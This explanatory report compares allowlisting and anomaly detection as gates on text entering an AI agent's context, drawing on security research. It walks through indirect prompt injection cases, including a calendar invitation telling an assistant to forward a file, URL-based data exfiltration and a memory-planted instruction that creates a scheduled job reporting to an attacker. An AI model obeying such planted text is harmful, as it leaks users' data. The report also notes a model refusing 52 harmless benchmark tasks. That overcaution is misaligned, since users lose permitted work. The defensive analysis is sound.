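# Allowlisting versus anomaly detection for content entering an AI agent's context

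## How outside text gets into an AI agent's context

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web search, a mailbox or a file store, and reading what they return. Strangers wrote much of this text, and some of them put instructions in it for the agent to obey. An admission gate checks each item of text to decide whether it may reach the model. Under allowlisting, the gate admits only what somebody has approved in advance, while under anomaly detection and related methods it admits everything except what looks abnormal or hostile. Network security engineers have weighed these two rules against each other for decades, and developers of AI agents now face the same choice with web pages and emails.

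### The agent loop

The word "agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then converts it into tokens, which are integers that stand for fragments of text. The model then generates tokens that form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends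 the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the user.

The context is all the text the model can see when it chooses its next step. Codex sends the full history with every request, so the context keeps growing until it nears the model's limit, when the program shortens it. A document the agent fetched at the second step can therefore still affect the ninth, as well as the agent's answer to the user's next question. Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a planted instruction can be stored in these notes and reappear long afterwards.

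### Instructions and data in one stream

The program running the agent tracks which text came from the user and which came from a web page. Codex, for example, attaches a role to each message (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) and records tool outputs as a separate type of entry. The model, however, receives trusted and untrusted text in a single sequence of tokens and processes all of it through the same layers, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains. Nothing in the architecture separates instructions the model should follow from text it should treat only as information.

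Programs that query databases using the language SQL had a similar weakness, which developers have largely fixed. If a website pastes a visitor's text into an SQL query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because they don't separate instructions from data and only predict the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

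Developers try to distinguish outside text by wrapping it in delimiters, labeling it as tool output and adding warnings against obeying it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary. One reason may be that models infer the source of a passage more from how it sounds than from the label around it, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

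### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. People first pictured a user typing a manipulative prompt into a chatbot, which is now called direct prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that when an application fetches outside material for a model, anyone who can write that material can give the model instructions. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Text on a web page worked even when human visitors could not see it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) also lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as carriers.

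Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise Thursday's meetings. The assistant calls the calendar tool, which returns three entries from colleagues and an invitation from outside the company. The invitation's description gives a time and a room, then says that the assistant should forward the file "Seating plan" to the organiser. The program adds all four entries to the model's context, which now contains two requests in plain English, one from the user and one from a stranger. If the model treats the stranger's request as part of its task, it retrieves the file and emails it to the organiser. This requires no stolen password, and every tool works as intended. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in 2025 that a Google invitation could carry planted instructions to Google's Gemini assistant and trigger actions the user never requested.

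The model might also summarise the four meetings and leave the file alone. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses that an input can contain an injection without the attack succeeding. A gate checks whether the input contains an injection, but the attack's success depends on what the model does afterwards and what the surrounding system lets it do.

### The gate and its two rules

An admission gate fits naturally between the tool's output and the context. In the calendar case, it would examine each of the four entries before the program appended them to the context.

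A default-deny gate blocks any content not covered by an allowlist, which may name senders, websites, individual documents or forms of content. If the company's list contains only colleagues' addresses, the gate drops the fourth entry whatever its wording, and it would also drop a genuine client's invitation.

A default-permit gate admits anything its detector does not flag. The detector may be an anomaly detector, which learns what normal items look like and flags departures from them, or an attack classifier, which learns from examples of both attacks and harmless items. Most detectors for prompt injection are attack classifiers. A default-permit gate would let the client's invitation through and might catch the sentence about the seating plan. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the common industry name for this arrangement, "AI firewalling", and expresses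 doubt that it catches well-developed attacks. The detector often has to recognize a lie without the background information needed to do so.

A single product can use both default-deny and default-permit rules. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's browser handles pages for an agent. For each task, a gating function that never sees untrusted web content lists the relevant origins (an origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address). Web pages often embed frames from other sites, such as advertisements, and under a default-deny rule the model does not receive the contents of any frame whose origin is not on the list. The first release used a simpler list, without a separate set of origins that the agent may read but not act on. A classifier then checks every page the agent sees, which is default-permit with detection.

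Chrome runs this classifier alongside the model and stops the agent from acting on content that the classifier flags. By then, the text has already entered the context. The classifier still belongs with the gates because it assesses the incoming text rather than a particular action.

### Defences on either side of the gate

Developers also address this problem by training models to disregard instructions that arrive in tool results, and by limiting what an agent may do, whatever it has read. The Frontier Model Forum's advice for an email agent includes both a gate on incoming content and a limit on action. The gate is to process mail only from trusted senders. The limit is to allow outbound mail only to approved recipients, which prevents the agent from emailing a file to anyone else even if it reads a planted instruction to do so.

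Test results can separate a model's own resistance to injected instructions from the protection a gate adds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, reports an automated attack on coding agents with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With extended reasoning on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 0.56% against Opus 5. Neither test used a gate, so the drop comes from the newer model. When Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions, the rate for Opus 5 fell to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 13 to 4. The attack was tuned on earlier models, so an attacker who tuned it to Opus 5 might do better.

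The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, compared with 3.7% without safeguards. That result required both a scan of incoming content and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so it can't be credited to the scan alone.

David C recommends that designers concentrate on fixed limits to what the system can do, and not merely on keeping malicious content away from the model. That seems right for stolen files and unwanted payments, because a firm limit holds even when every earlier defence has failed. However, some harms involve no forbidden action. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. A paper filled with praise for itself can bias the review without the agent making any tool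 call that its user would object to. Limits on action would not prevent this, and a gate would help only by keeping the praise out, which is awkward when the agent's job is to read the paper. The three defences complement each other, but this report is about the gate and whether it should use allowlisting or anomaly detection.

### What intrusion detection has to do with it

Much of the evidence on choosing between allowlisting and anomaly detection comes from the older field of intrusion detection. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic, or the record of what programs do on a single machine, for signs of a break-in. Attacks are rare, and attackers change their methods once they learn what the system catches. A gate that screens content entering an agent's context faces much the same problem, because most of the content is harmless and the few hostile items come from people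 who adapt.

Detecting attacks in network traffic differs from screening an agent's inputs in at least two ways. Network traffic follows published formats, whereas an email can phrase the same request in endless ways. An analyst can also review a network detector's alarm and decide what to do, while an agent's gate usually has to allow or block content before the model takes its next step. Past experience with network detection should therefore be a better guide to the statistics of rare events and the behaviour of attackers than to the specific signs a detector should look for.

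### Counting a gate's errors

Both fields describe a detector's performance with the same four outcomes. A hostile item here is one that contains a planted instruction, whether or not the model would have followed it.

| | Item is hostile | Item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate flags it** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP): a false alarm |
| **Gate admits it** | False negative (FN): a missed attack | True negative (TN) |

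Three ratios follow from the table:

- The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of hostile items that the gate flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the gate flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- The base rate is the share of all items that are hostile: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

A laboratory can estimate a filter's detection rate from malicious test items alone and its false-positive rate from benign ones alone, so the test set can contain any mix of the two. The base rate is the share of incoming items that are malicious, and it doesn't depend on the filter. All three rates are needed to calculate, with Bayes' theorem, how often an alarm is genuine.

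False positives are often reasonable mistakes. When Google searched a public archive of web pages for planted instructions in 2026, an overwhelming number of false positives hampered the work. Many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted prompt injections to explain them. A default-deny gate also blocks some harmless items and admits some hostile ones, but its errors depend on which sources someone has listed.

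### A running example

Suppose an office agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and each task brings in 10 tool results. The gate then checks 10,000 items a day. If exactly one of them is hostile, the base rate is 0.01%, and the false-positive rate applies to the other 9,999 items. With one attack a day, the effect of the detection rate is visible only over many days. For example, a gate that catches 90% of hostile items will miss about ten in a hundred days.

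All of these figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Ten results per task is reasonable for short office tasks but low for heavier work, since Bolin notes that a coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. The single hostile item is the least certain figure. A company that attackers have targeted would see more, and an agent that reads only internal mail might go months without one. Counting each tool result as one item is also a simplification, because one page of search results can contain text from a dozen authors.

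## Default-deny: what an allowlist can list

A default-deny gate's behaviour depends mostly on what its allowlist contains. For an AI agent, the list can contain websites, exact web addresses or kinds of value. A related method labels content with its source and limits what the agent may do after reading it. All of these methods rely on the default-deny rule, which predates the web.

### Fail-safe defaults

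*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives eight principles for controlling access to stored data. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access by default and specify when to grant it, rather than grant access by default and specify when to refuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

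They preferred the first approach because its failures are safer and easier to notice. The designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and a default of refusal keeps everyone out of those objects instead of letting everyone in. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person soon complains. If a list of prohibitions is wrong, it tends to admit someone who shouldn't have access, and this can go unnoticed because people doing ordinary work rarely try to open files they have no business with.

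Suppose the company in the calendar example forgets to put a client on its list of permitted senders. The gate drops the client's invitation, the client calls to ask why nobody came, and an administrator adds the address. If the company instead keeps a list of banned senders and doesn't know about the attacker, the hostile invitation goes through and nothing looks wrong.

The argument has two weak points when the reader is an agent. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote only that a faulty permission list *tends* to refuse, and an entry that is too broad lets in content it shouldn't. An administrator who lists a supplier's whole mail domain admits every mailbox there, and no one will complain. The argument also depends on someone noticing the refusal. A person who can't open a file sees an error message, but an assistant that receives three calendar entries out of four can write a summary of three meetings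 that looks complete. A default-deny gate for an agent should therefore tell the user what it held back, because otherwise its mistakes can go unnoticed as easily as those of a denylist.

### What application allowlists name

Application allowlisting applies the same rule to software, so a computer runs only the programs on a list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) compares the ways a list can identify a program. ("Whitelist" is the older word for an allowlist.) Three of them show the trade-off most clearly. The last uses a cryptographic hash, a short value that is computed from a file's contents and changes whenever they do.

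| The list names | It admits | Someone must update it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A folder path | Every program in the folder | Rarely | Anyone who can write to the folder can run anything |
| A publisher's signature | Every program the publisher has signed | For a new publisher or a new signing key | Old versions with known flaws still run |
| An exact hash | One version of one file | For every new program and every patch | A stale list blocks patched software |

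The finer entries admit less but take more work to maintain. With a list of hashes, someone must add the hash of each patched version and remove the hash of the vulnerable version it replaces. Sedgewick and colleagues judged a combination of signatures and hashes the most accurate, but warned that the upkeep could be a significant burden. Many products reduce this burden by naming "trusted updaters", such as patch-management software, whose files go onto the list automatically. Sedgewick and colleagues recommended allowlisting mainly for centrally managed machines with a stable set of programs, and said that organisations would need dedicated staff to maintain it.

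An allowlist makes a gate default-deny only when the gate blocks everything that is not on the list. Most allowlisting products also have an audit mode, which records unlisted programs but lets them run. This helps administrators find gaps in the list before they switch on enforcement, but until they do, the computer is default-permit.

The content an agent reads changes faster than the software on a computer. Almost every email is new, so nobody can list its hash in advance, and news pages and search results change from hour to hour. Exact hashes can still work for a fixed set of manuals or policies, but for most of what an agent reads, the allowlist has to use something people know before the content arrives.

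### Listing the source

Chrome's list for agents, Agent Origin Sets, contains web origins. Parker explains that agents have to work across sites, for example by collecting ingredients on one and filling a shopping cart on another. The user may be logged in to many accounts in the same browser. Chrome normally keeps sites apart, but a hijacked agent free to visit any of them could carry private data from one to another.

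The design works in these steps:

1. The planning model, which reads web pages, proposes the origins it needs for the user's task.
2. The gating function, which sees no untrusted web content, picks out the relevant ones and sorts them into two sets. The agent may only read from origins in the first set, and may also click and type on those in the second.
3. Chrome withholds embedded frames that come from any other origin.
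4. If the planner wants to visit a new origin, a model that sees only metadata about the proposed action checks its relevance before Chrome adds the origin and opens the page. The same check applies when a page sends the browser elsewhere by itself.

In the shopping example, the recipe site could be readable and the grocer's site writable, while an advertiser's frame on the recipe page would be in neither set. The agent could send a list of ingredients to the grocer but not to the advertiser. The user can also share pages directly with the agent. The planner can then use the content of those pages, but it still can't add an origin without approval.

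Google left the read-only set out of the first release, and Parker wrote that the balance would be hard to get right until the team saw how users' tasks ran into the limits. With only one set, a site that the agent just needs to read is treated the same as a site where it may act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post about Chrome for businesses, again describes limiting the agent to origins relevant to the task but does not mention separate sets.

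Allowlisting an origin is like allowlisting a folder path. One entry covers thousands of pages and rarely needs changing, but it also covers any hostile review or comment a stranger posts on the site. The rule about frames removes some outside text that a list of whole pages would let through, but it can't separate the site owner's words from a visitor's when both come from the same origin.

### Listing the exact address

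OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a list with much more specific entries, designed for a different danger. A URL can carry data as well as identify a page. If planted text causes an agent to load a URL on the attacker's site with the user's email address added to the end, the attacker can read that email address in the site's logs. The user may see nothing, because the request might be for an image that loads in the background.

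OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites but gave two reasons why this falls short. Many legitimate sites have redirects, so a link to a trusted domain can forward the agent to an attacker's server. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, because people use many sites beyond the few most popular, and false alarms can train users to click through without thinking.

Its alternative is to let the agent fetch an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler finds public pages much as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An address that existed before the conversation and independently of it is unlikely to contain secrets from that conversation. If the crawler has no record of the address, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the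 link. Chrome similarly restricts addresses written by its model to known public ones.

The rule gives a fine-grained list without the usual upkeep, because the crawler adds the entries. The crawler can do this because an entry in its index means only that the address is public, whereas a hash on an application allowlist identifies a file that somebody considers good. OpenAI states that the rule does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. An attacker can publish a hostile page and wait for a crawler to find it, or change a page whose address is already in the index. The rule is default-deny for outgoing requests, but if it were used to filter incoming text, it would admit almost any established public page.

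### Listing the form

A gate can also restrict the form in which content reaches the model, regardless of who wrote it. This approach grew out of *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. It stores its results under names such as "email-summary-1". The privileged model can have the program display that item but can't read it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) stresses this last condition, since reading the item would again expose a model with tools to untrusted content.

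Some designs let selected values cross to the privileged side. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) permits a short list of data types, including whole numbers and true-or-false answers, and refuses free text, on the grounds that a number or a yes can't express a command. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies this idea to web pages. An agent can ask the quarantined model whether a product review is positive or negative, and gets the answer only if it fits the type declared in the question.

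Here the allowlist contains types. In the calendar example, it might admit a start time, a duration and a choice from the company's own meeting rooms. The sentence about forwarding the seating plan fits none of these, so it is blocked. The client's genuine invitation gets through even though nobody listed the client, which is an advantage over a list of senders. But a value can have the right type and still be false. A planted sentence could make the quarantined model report a bad review as positive or give the wrong time for a meeting.

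### CaMeL and its cost

False values matter more when the agent acts on them. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in his pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model extracts the address. But a line planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which would pass a type check because it is a valid email address.

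DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program. When a step needs something from untrusted text, such as Bob's address, the program calls the quarantined model to get a value of a stated type. The interpreter records which values came from which others. It also attaches tags, called capabilities, which according to *CaMeLoT* (2026) record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their tags. In Willison's example, the email goes out automatically only if the recipient is a trusted address, and otherwise the system can ask the user.

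Outside text can therefore change a value or determine which branch the program follows, but it can't add a step that the privileged model didn't write. No outside text enters the privileged model's context. The drawback is that this model must plan without seeing any of the data.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the downside with five models. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard test of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, so that an orchestrating agent delegated work to specialised agents. Each model attempted 97 harmless tasks and 949 task instances containing planted instructions. In the CaMeL condition, every agent ran CaMeL separately.

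| Model | Harmless tasks completed, no CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks, perhaps because the test resembled an attack. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with it. On AssetOpsBench, a test built around industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 5.4 points for GPT-5.5.

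These figures come from teams of agents, so a single agent might lose more or less. They also exclude the effect of security policies, because Peters-Gill and colleagues set none. The losses come from separating the plan from the data, and policies that deny some tool calls could add to them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a worse result for a single agent. An adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system, although none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

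Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the need for a further step became clear only from the result of an earlier one. If a meeting note says that the figures are in another file, an ordinary agent can open that file, but a CaMeL program can do so only if the privileged model anticipated the need. The experimenters also had to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model can't see the outputs.

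On the adapted AgentDojo test, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion by 13 points and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. This is weak evidence against the defence, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for this model. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to large-scale adaptive testing that broke every frontier model it covered. CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on how persuasive an attack is. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL had a clear benefit, but it also halved the number of harmless tasks the model finished.

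### Labels that stay with the content

A gate that checks each item once cannot control how the item is used after admission. Saltzer and Schroeder described a way to keep some control, which they called "putting strings on information". Their example was ADEPT, an early time-sharing system that tracked the classification of everything used to create a file and gave the file the highest of those classifications. Agent designers now use the same idea and call it information-flow control.

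*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. When an agent combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them was untrusted and secret if any was secret. A policy then uses the labels to decide whether to allow a proposed action. One such policy in *Flowsh* (2026) allows data to leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. Labels can be more detailed, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a web agent could label text with its origin. In the calendar example, the outsider's invitation would enter the context with its label attached. The assistant could summarise it, but if the assistant then tried to email the seating plan, the program could detect that the inputs included an outsider's text and block the email.

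This rule governs what the agent does with content more than whether the content enters its context, so it is similar to the limits on action described earlier. It is default-deny if the system lists the permitted combinations of source and action and refuses all others.

In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) develop such a rule for agents that run continuously and keep a memory. In one of their scenarios, an attacker emails the agent a tip about a "daily health-check", with a web address in it, and the agent summarises the tip in its notes. Days later the owner asks for the health check, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. By then the hostile text looks like one of the agent's own notes, and the owner has asked for the action.

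Their design tags each incoming item b with its channel, sender and device. If τ(b) is the set of tags given to an item on arrival and Π(b) is the set it has accumulated, then for anything made from items b₁ to bₙ:

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = the union, over all i, of τ(bᵢ) and Π(bᵢ)

The summary in the agent's notes and the scheduled job therefore both keep the email's tag. Before any action with an outside or lasting effect, the gate collects the tags of everything that has appeared in the model's context during the session. If it can't account for every input, it denies the action. Maloyan and Namiot have not yet measured how many attacks this stops. Under the formula, tags accumulate and never disappear, so once an assistant has read one stranger's email, every later action in that session carries the stranger's tag, and even a routine reply might need the owner's approval.

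One way to limit this is to keep untrusted text out of the context until the agent needs it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes FIDES, which stores tool results in variables, as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the agent read a variable, but doing so makes the agent's context untrusted and rules out some later actions.

Another way is to track the text itself. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) registers fragments of what an agent has read, then checks whether they appear in an outgoing tool call. A call that copies nothing can pass even after the agent has read something untrusted. But six of the eleven harmless file-processing scenarios still produced denials, because legitimate work often copies text from one place to another. An attack also got past the check by rewriting a parameter so that it no longer matched.

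Labels on data protect an agent only as far as the software carries them. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, an orchestrating agent asked a second agent for information on job applicants, then put a summary into its request to a third agent that handled messages. The summary carried an instruction planted in the applicant database. The third agent treated the entire request as coming from its user and sent the data to an outside address. A revised protocol, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack on the benchmark succeeded against it, but completion of harmless tasks fell further, from 38.1% to 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

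Labels can also fail inside a single program. Suppose a CaMeL program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the flag still holds the program's own "no" and looks trusted, although its value depends on the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified this kind of gap in CaMeL's interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits it.

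In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) put the labels inside the language model. Their software marks each token as coming from the operator, the model's earlier output, the user or an external source. They then alter and retrain the model so that its output gives much less weight to external tokens. The attack success rate was close to zero on four datasets. This is better described as training resistance than as an allowlist, because external text still enters the context and learned weights determine how much it counts.

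### When a model writes the list

Administrators write traditional allowlists before work begins. Chrome creates its list only after the user sets a task, and a model helps decide what goes on it. Progent, a system described in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), likewise generates a policy from the user's request, granting only the privileges the task needs, and enforces it on later tool calls. A model's guess about relevance may not count as express permission.

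An allowlist written by a model is still default-deny, as long as the system refuses everything the model left out. If Chrome's gating function omits an origin that the task needs, the agent can't read it and the task may fail, which is the kind of failure Saltzer and Schroeder preferred. If the function approves an unnecessary origin, no failure reveals the error, and the same is true of an administrator's careless entry. But a model works faster and may write a new list for every task, so nobody is likely to review each one. Even so, a narrow list for one task can expose an agent to less than a broad list that an administrator wrote to cover a year's work.

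The content being judged must also not influence the allowlist. If a model reads a page and then adds it to the list because it seems harmless, the gate is really a classifier, and an attacker can write a page that persuades the model to admit it. Progent avoids this by working from the user's request. Chrome's design is slightly weaker because a planner that has read hostile pages can propose new origins. The gating function doesn't receive those pages, but an attacker can register a domain with a name that looks relevant.

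Saltzer and Schroeder had a useful test for lists that change. They wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara could reach a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change the list, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it. The same checks apply to the author of a web page when an allowlist controls what enters an agent's context.

### When the user clicks "allow"

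Some gates ask the user about anything that isn't on the list. Sedgewick and colleagues called this mode "user prompting" and distinguished it from "whitelist enforcement", in which the computer blocks every unlisted program. In user prompting, the computer asks the user, or sometimes an administrator, to accept or reject each program that is on neither the allowlist nor the list of banned software.

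A gate that asks the user about unlisted items is still default-deny if it blocks an item when nobody answers. An agent working unattended overnight would then do without the item. If the gate lets the item in when the prompt expires, it is default-permit. A click from the user counts as express permission, but it means the list is being written by someone in the middle of another task. People who see too many prompts tend to stop reading them.

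How much a user allows with one click depends on the design. "Always allow this site" allowlists a whole origin, including pages that don't exist yet. AGATE ties an approval to one session and the exact details of one tool call, with an expiry time and a limit on uses, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. Maloyan and Namiot go further and limit each approval to a single action. Their approvals arrive through a separate channel that the model cannot write to. Otherwise, a hijacked agent might be able to supply its own approval.

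Approval to read content is also harder to withdraw than approval to run a program. A user can remove a site from the allowlist, but the text the agent has already read stays in its context, and perhaps in its notes. Fully undoing the permission requires provenance labels that identify which text came from that site and what the agent produced from it, and a simple allowlist doesn't keep those labels.

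## Anomaly detection: judging content against a model of normal

Anomaly detection needs only a record of what usually happens, not a list of approved content or a description of any attack. Dorothy Denning gave the idea its standard form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987).

### Denning's assumption

Denning assumed that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system will use the system abnormally, so software can find break-ins by looking for unusual patterns of use. Her model keeps a statistical profile of each user or program. One of the simplest profiles stores the mean and standard deviation of a measurement's past values, and the software flags any new value more than d standard deviations from the mean. If a clerk opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and d is 4, the software flags any day with more than 60 files or fewer than 20.

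Most later detectors have the same structure. They use harmless items to build a function s that gives each new item x a score, and they flag x when s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Raising t reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

Denning's assumption explains why such a detector might catch attacks, but for the detector to be usable, harmless activity must rarely look abnormal. The clerk may open 200 files when the annual accounts are due, more than the 40 that an intruder with the clerk's password might open.

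### A monitor built from system calls

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes an anomaly detector that monitored the system calls of Unix programs running with special privileges. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file, and a program can do little damage without making one. The detector recorded only the order of the calls, leaving out details such as which file the program opened.

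The monitor learns by noting which calls follow which at short range. Their worked example starts with a normal trace of eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The call mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit returns how much of a resource the program may use. With a window of four calls, the monitor pairs each call with each of the next three and stores every pair.

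| Call | One call later | Two calls later | Three calls later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Now suppose a later run has "open" where the second mmap used to be:

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Four pairs in this trace do not appear in the table: "open" three calls after "open", "open" two calls after "read", "open" directly after "open", and "getrlimit" two calls after "open". A trace of L calls with a look-ahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3, that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

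Forrest and colleagues mainly tested sendmail, a program that delivers email, with windows of 5, 6 and 11 system calls. They sent it 112 artificial messages that varied in features such as length, content and forwarding, which produced more than 1.5 million calls. With a window of six, the table of normal behaviour held only about 1,500 pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The method depends on this regularity, because if a program produced every possible pattern in normal use, nothing it did could count as abnormal.

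They then compared other traces with the table, again with a window of six.

| Trace | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary runs of other programs | 4.8–32.1% |
| Attack that overflows a buffer through the system log (four runs) | 1.5–4.2% |
| Attack that makes sendmail append a message to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack on the printing program lpr, compared with lpr's own table | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old mail alias called "decode" | 0.3% |
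| Two failed break-ins | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two accounts that forward mail to each other endlessly | 1.8% |

Normal sendmail scored zero only because the experimenters had kept adding harmless mismatches to the table until none remained, so the 1996 results don't measure false alarms in real use. The forwarding loop, a configuration mistake rather than an attack, scored six times as high as the decode attack. Any threshold low enough to catch that attack would therefore also flag the loop.

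In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) replaced the pairs with exact sequences of ten calls, and needed 1,318 of them to describe sendmail's normal behavior. They also scored each mismatch as the fraction of the ten positions in which a new sequence differed from the closest stored one. Most successful attacks reached 0.5 to 0.7, though the decode attack sometimes reached only 0.2.

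This time they also measured false alarms, on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over two weeks. After learning from 700 print jobs, the monitor raised about one false alarm per 100 further jobs, or two a day. Learning from 1,400 jobs halved that rate. They had set the threshold to catch the only printing attack they had, so catching a subtler attack might have required a lower threshold and caused more false alarms.

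### Is a table of normal behaviour an allowlist?

The monitor's system-call table is much like an allowlist, since it stores acceptable patterns and the monitor flags everything else. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) distinguishes anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a user or a computer as suspect, from policy detection, which relies on an advance decision about what is undesirable. A policy can be default-permit, such as a list of known attack patterns, or default-deny, such as an allowlist. On this division, the table belongs to anomaly detection because it comes from observation, though it could fairly be called a learned allowlist.

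When a system learns its allowlist from past traffic, nobody has expressly permitted the entries. Suppose the company in the calendar example records every address that sends it mail for three months, then blocks all others. It now refuses unknown senders just as a default-deny gate would, but its list includes any attacker who wrote during those three months and omits any client who didn't. Hofmeyr and colleagues recognised the danger of recording an attack as normal. They could rule out the printing attack during training because it needs 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and the site never had more than 200 in a day, but they had no comparable check for attacks they didn't know about.

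A list learned from observation can also be tighter than a written policy. Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguish normal behaviour from legal behaviour, which includes everything a program may properly do. A program that runs out of disk space may execute error-handling code that is legal but rarely runs. A policy written from the program's code would probably allow this, but their monitor flags it. Several of their false alarms came from such events, including a full disk and a missing printer file, and an administrator would have wanted to know about both.

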